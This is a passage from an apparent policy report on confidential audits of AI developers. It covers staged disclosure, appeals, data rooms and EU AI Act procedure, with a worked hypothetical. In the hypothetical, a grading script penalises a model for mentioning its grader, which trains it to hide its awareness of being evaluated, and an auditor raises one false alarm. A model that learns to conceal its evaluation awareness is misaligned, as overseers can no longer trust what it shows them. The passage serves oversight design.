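A sealed audit can leave the regulator without the evidence behind a finding. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar situation in its 2013 Kadi II judgment. A United Nations committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU had frozen his assets. The European Commission had the committee's summary of its reasons but not the evidence behind them.

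The court ruled that once Kadi challenged the EU authority's reasons, the authority had to show that they were sound, and Kadi did not have to disprove them. The authority did not need to produce all of its evidence, and one sufficiently detailed and well-supported reason would have been enough. But if it could not produce what the court asked for, the court would decide on the material the court had.

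The court found four of the summary's five reasons specific enough to answer, but the fifth omitted which companies were involved and when the conduct took place. Kadi won because the authorities could not support any of the five well enough to justify keeping him on the list.

A regulator that fined a developer based on a signed "yes" would be in a similar position, because it could produce the signature but not the episodes. It is unclear how much weight a court would give the signature. The enclave therefore has to keep the evidence, or an encrypted log of it, in a form that a court can open later.

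### Showing secrets to a few people

Competition regulators often have to show an accused company evidence that contains other companies' secrets. The European Union's *Access to the case file and protection of confidential information* (2019), a note to the OECD, explains how the European Commission does this. The accused company can see the file once it has received the formal objections against it. It gets an index of the whole file, with summaries or edited versions of the secret documents, which might give a range instead of an exact figure.

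If that is not enough, the Commission can set up a data room, where a limited group reads the documents under strict rules. Data rooms suit very large files and technical data that only specialists can use. The companies can also negotiate a confidentiality ring, an agreement about who may read the documents and what they may do with them. An independent Hearing Officer settles disputes about access.

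The European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* describes data rooms as an exceptional tool and says that confidentiality rings save companies from preparing redacted versions. CMS's *European Commission*, a law firm's summary of guidance for national courts, mentions a narrower option in which only a court-appointed expert reads the confidential material. That would suit an AI case in which most of the qualified experts also work for rival developers.

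Some secrets also lose their value with time. Chambers' *Confidentiality claims in closed investigation files* points out that many documents in competition files concern practices from years or decades ago and may no longer be confidential. Restrictions on an audit excerpt could likewise expire on a set date unless the developer justified renewing them.

### Procedural rights under the EU AI Act

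The European Commission's regulation on AI evaluations and fines uses several of these methods. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence.

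The developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file, but they may not tell the developer what is in it. They have one week to ask for a version that the developer can see. Until three years after the investigation ends, they must report it if they join the developer or a competitor. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

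If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101*.

These rights cover documents in the Commission's file, but an auditor's log that never leaves the enclave might not be part of that file. The Commission might also treat the auditor's notes as internal documents, which the developer generally has no right to see. The audit plan should therefore state that the log belongs to the file. The regulation lets a developer object that an appointed expert is not independent, and the plan could extend that right to the AI model the expert uses.

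The developer also cannot see the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. But in an urgent case the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, so a false alarm could do most of its damage before the developer has any formal way to correct it. An appeal inside the enclave could take only days, without anyone outside having to see the evidence.

### A policy in four stages

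Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure that discloses progressively more and ends by attributing each failed check to either technical error or malice, but does not specify the steps. The table shows one possible set of steps for a domestic regulator, with illustrative time limits and budgets.

| Stage | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Leakage budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict | The monthly schedule | Overseer and developer, with an encrypted note for the developer after a "breach" | Same hour each month; 14 days to appeal | 2.6 bits, plus 4.1 for an appeal |
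| 2. Score and closed form | A "breach" that the developer has not overturned, two "unsure" verdicts in a row, or a recheck that contradicts a clean result | Overseer and developer | One day after the appeal fails or the period ends, or immediately in an emergency; 14 days to dispute entries | About 42 bits |
| 3. Excerpts read under confidentiality | Severity 4 or 5, an unresolved dispute, or a planned fine | A few named officials, outside lawyers and technical experts, in a data room | Opens within 7 days; 21 days to read and respond | About 2,000 bits, in a separate budget |
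| 4. Public summary | The case closes, whatever the outcome | Everyone | 30 days | No new bits, because it repeats entries the overseer already has |

Missing a deadline moves the case forward, so a developer gains nothing by stalling. The developer can appeal each finding once, inside the enclave, and the appeal can combine several pieces of evidence. The ledger records either that there was no appeal or that the appeal succeeded or failed for one of eight standard reasons. That makes 17 possible outcomes, or 4.1 bits.

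The stage 2 form is the ten-field incident report without the task type, plus a severity level for each of the five dimensions. In one year, the budget would cover 12 verdicts, two appeals, two forms and one recheck of a clean result at the overseer's request. Together they could reveal about 125 bits, leaving 3 of the earlier example's 128 bits for differences in timing. A third serious case would need extra bits, which the plan should grant automatically.

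Excerpts do not fit into any budget of that size. The 2,000 bits allow for 120 tokens of quoted text, which could in principle carry several encryption keys. At this stage, the main protections are keeping keys out of the enclave, fixing in advance how the auditor chooses passages, and limiting who can read them. A reader who learns a valuable design idea cannot forget it, which is a good reason to exclude experts who work for competitors.

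A regulator with the Commission's powers could skip these stages and ask for employee-level access from the start. It might still prefer them for routine monitoring, because most cases would end at the first stage and its staff would have fewer secrets to protect.

### The grading script, and a false alarm

Suppose the hypothetical developer's first alarm comes in May. The auditor has found 140 episodes, above the agreed threshold of 120, in which a script deducted points for text in a field called "draft". The auditor assumed this field held the model's private reasoning, so it reports a "breach".

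The encrypted note lists the episodes, and the developer quickly sees the mistake. The "draft" field holds the final answers the model submitted, which the pledge does not cover. The developer appeals with a follow-up question, asking whether the text in each "draft" field matches the answer the model submitted. An ordinary program compares the field with a log of submitted answers that the developer had committed to before the audit, and all 140 match.

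The enclave accepts the appeal, and the reason is recorded in the ledger as "misread field". The overseer never receives a form, and the false alarm has used at most 6.7 bits. The two sides add a description of the field to the plan so that the auditor does not misread it again.

In June, the auditor examines run B and finds the 412 episodes in which the grading script penalised the model for mentioning the grader. The verdict is again "breach". The developer appeals, saying the script ran only in tests whose results the developer discarded. The enclave checks the mode recorded for each episode and recalculates the rewards. All 412 episodes were part of the real training and the penalties counted, so the appeal fails.

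The next day, the overseer receives the completed form, which dates the breach to March and April. The severity is 4 under the rubric that assigns the highest level that applies. The developer accepts the count but claims that the script ran only in April. A severity of 4 is already enough to open the data room.

There, the officials and outside experts read the relevant line of the script, two log entries with the task text masked, and the engineer's comment about fixing the script after launch. The comment is dated March, which weakens the developer's claim about April but doesn't disprove it, because the engineer could have written the comment before anyone ran the script. The comment is much stronger evidence that someone knew about the problem.

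The regulator interviews the engineer, who says that a manager postponed the fix. If the pledge corresponds to a legal duty, the regulator can now send preliminary findings that allege negligence. The developer then has 21 days to answer and can include any explanation the manager has for the delay. The regulator can also ask the developer to correct the script and retest the model.

When the case closes, the public summary reports a confirmed breach of the pledge, with a severity of 4 and about 400 affected episodes in a sample of 10,000. It also lists the May alarm as cleared on appeal, so readers can see that the auditor makes mistakes. It does not mention spreadsheets, the script or the engineer. If the regulator later publishes statistics about customers' records across many audits, it can add noise to protect individual customers.

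### The five formats compared

The table compares the formats when an overseer uses each one alone. The figures in bits are ceilings.

| Format | What it reveals of weights | What it reveals of training data | What action it supports | Who can contest it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | At most 1 bit per yes or no | Only the fact in the question, though that could be a sensitive one | Asking for information, routine monitoring, clearing a model on one precise point | The developer, if the question is specific; the overseer can ask for a recheck | Most alarms can be false when breaches are rare |
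| Severity score | 2.3 bits, or 11.6 with all five levels | Changes between scores can show the effect of new data | Ranking cases and opening investigations | The developer, if it can see the levels and the rubric; the overseer can have another judge score the case | The judge or the rubric puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold |
| Structured incident report | About 33 bits for ten fields | Combined fields can reveal the mix of tasks | Demanding records, ordering tests, proposing a fix | The developer, one entry at a time; the overseer can look for inconsistencies | The form has no option for what happened |
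| Redacted excerpts | Up to 16.6 bits per token, enough for a key or a design secret | Actual text, which may include personal data | Orders and fines that need proof of fault | The developer, and anyone allowed to read the excerpts | Selected passages mislead, or readers guess what is under the masks |
| Differentially private summary | Up to 13.3 bits per count, and the added noise does not protect facts about the model | The overall mix, but very little about any one record | Asking about a pattern, comparing developers, checking a fix | The developer can recount, but nobody can tell from the release which episodes are in dispute | It misses a serious event that happened only once |
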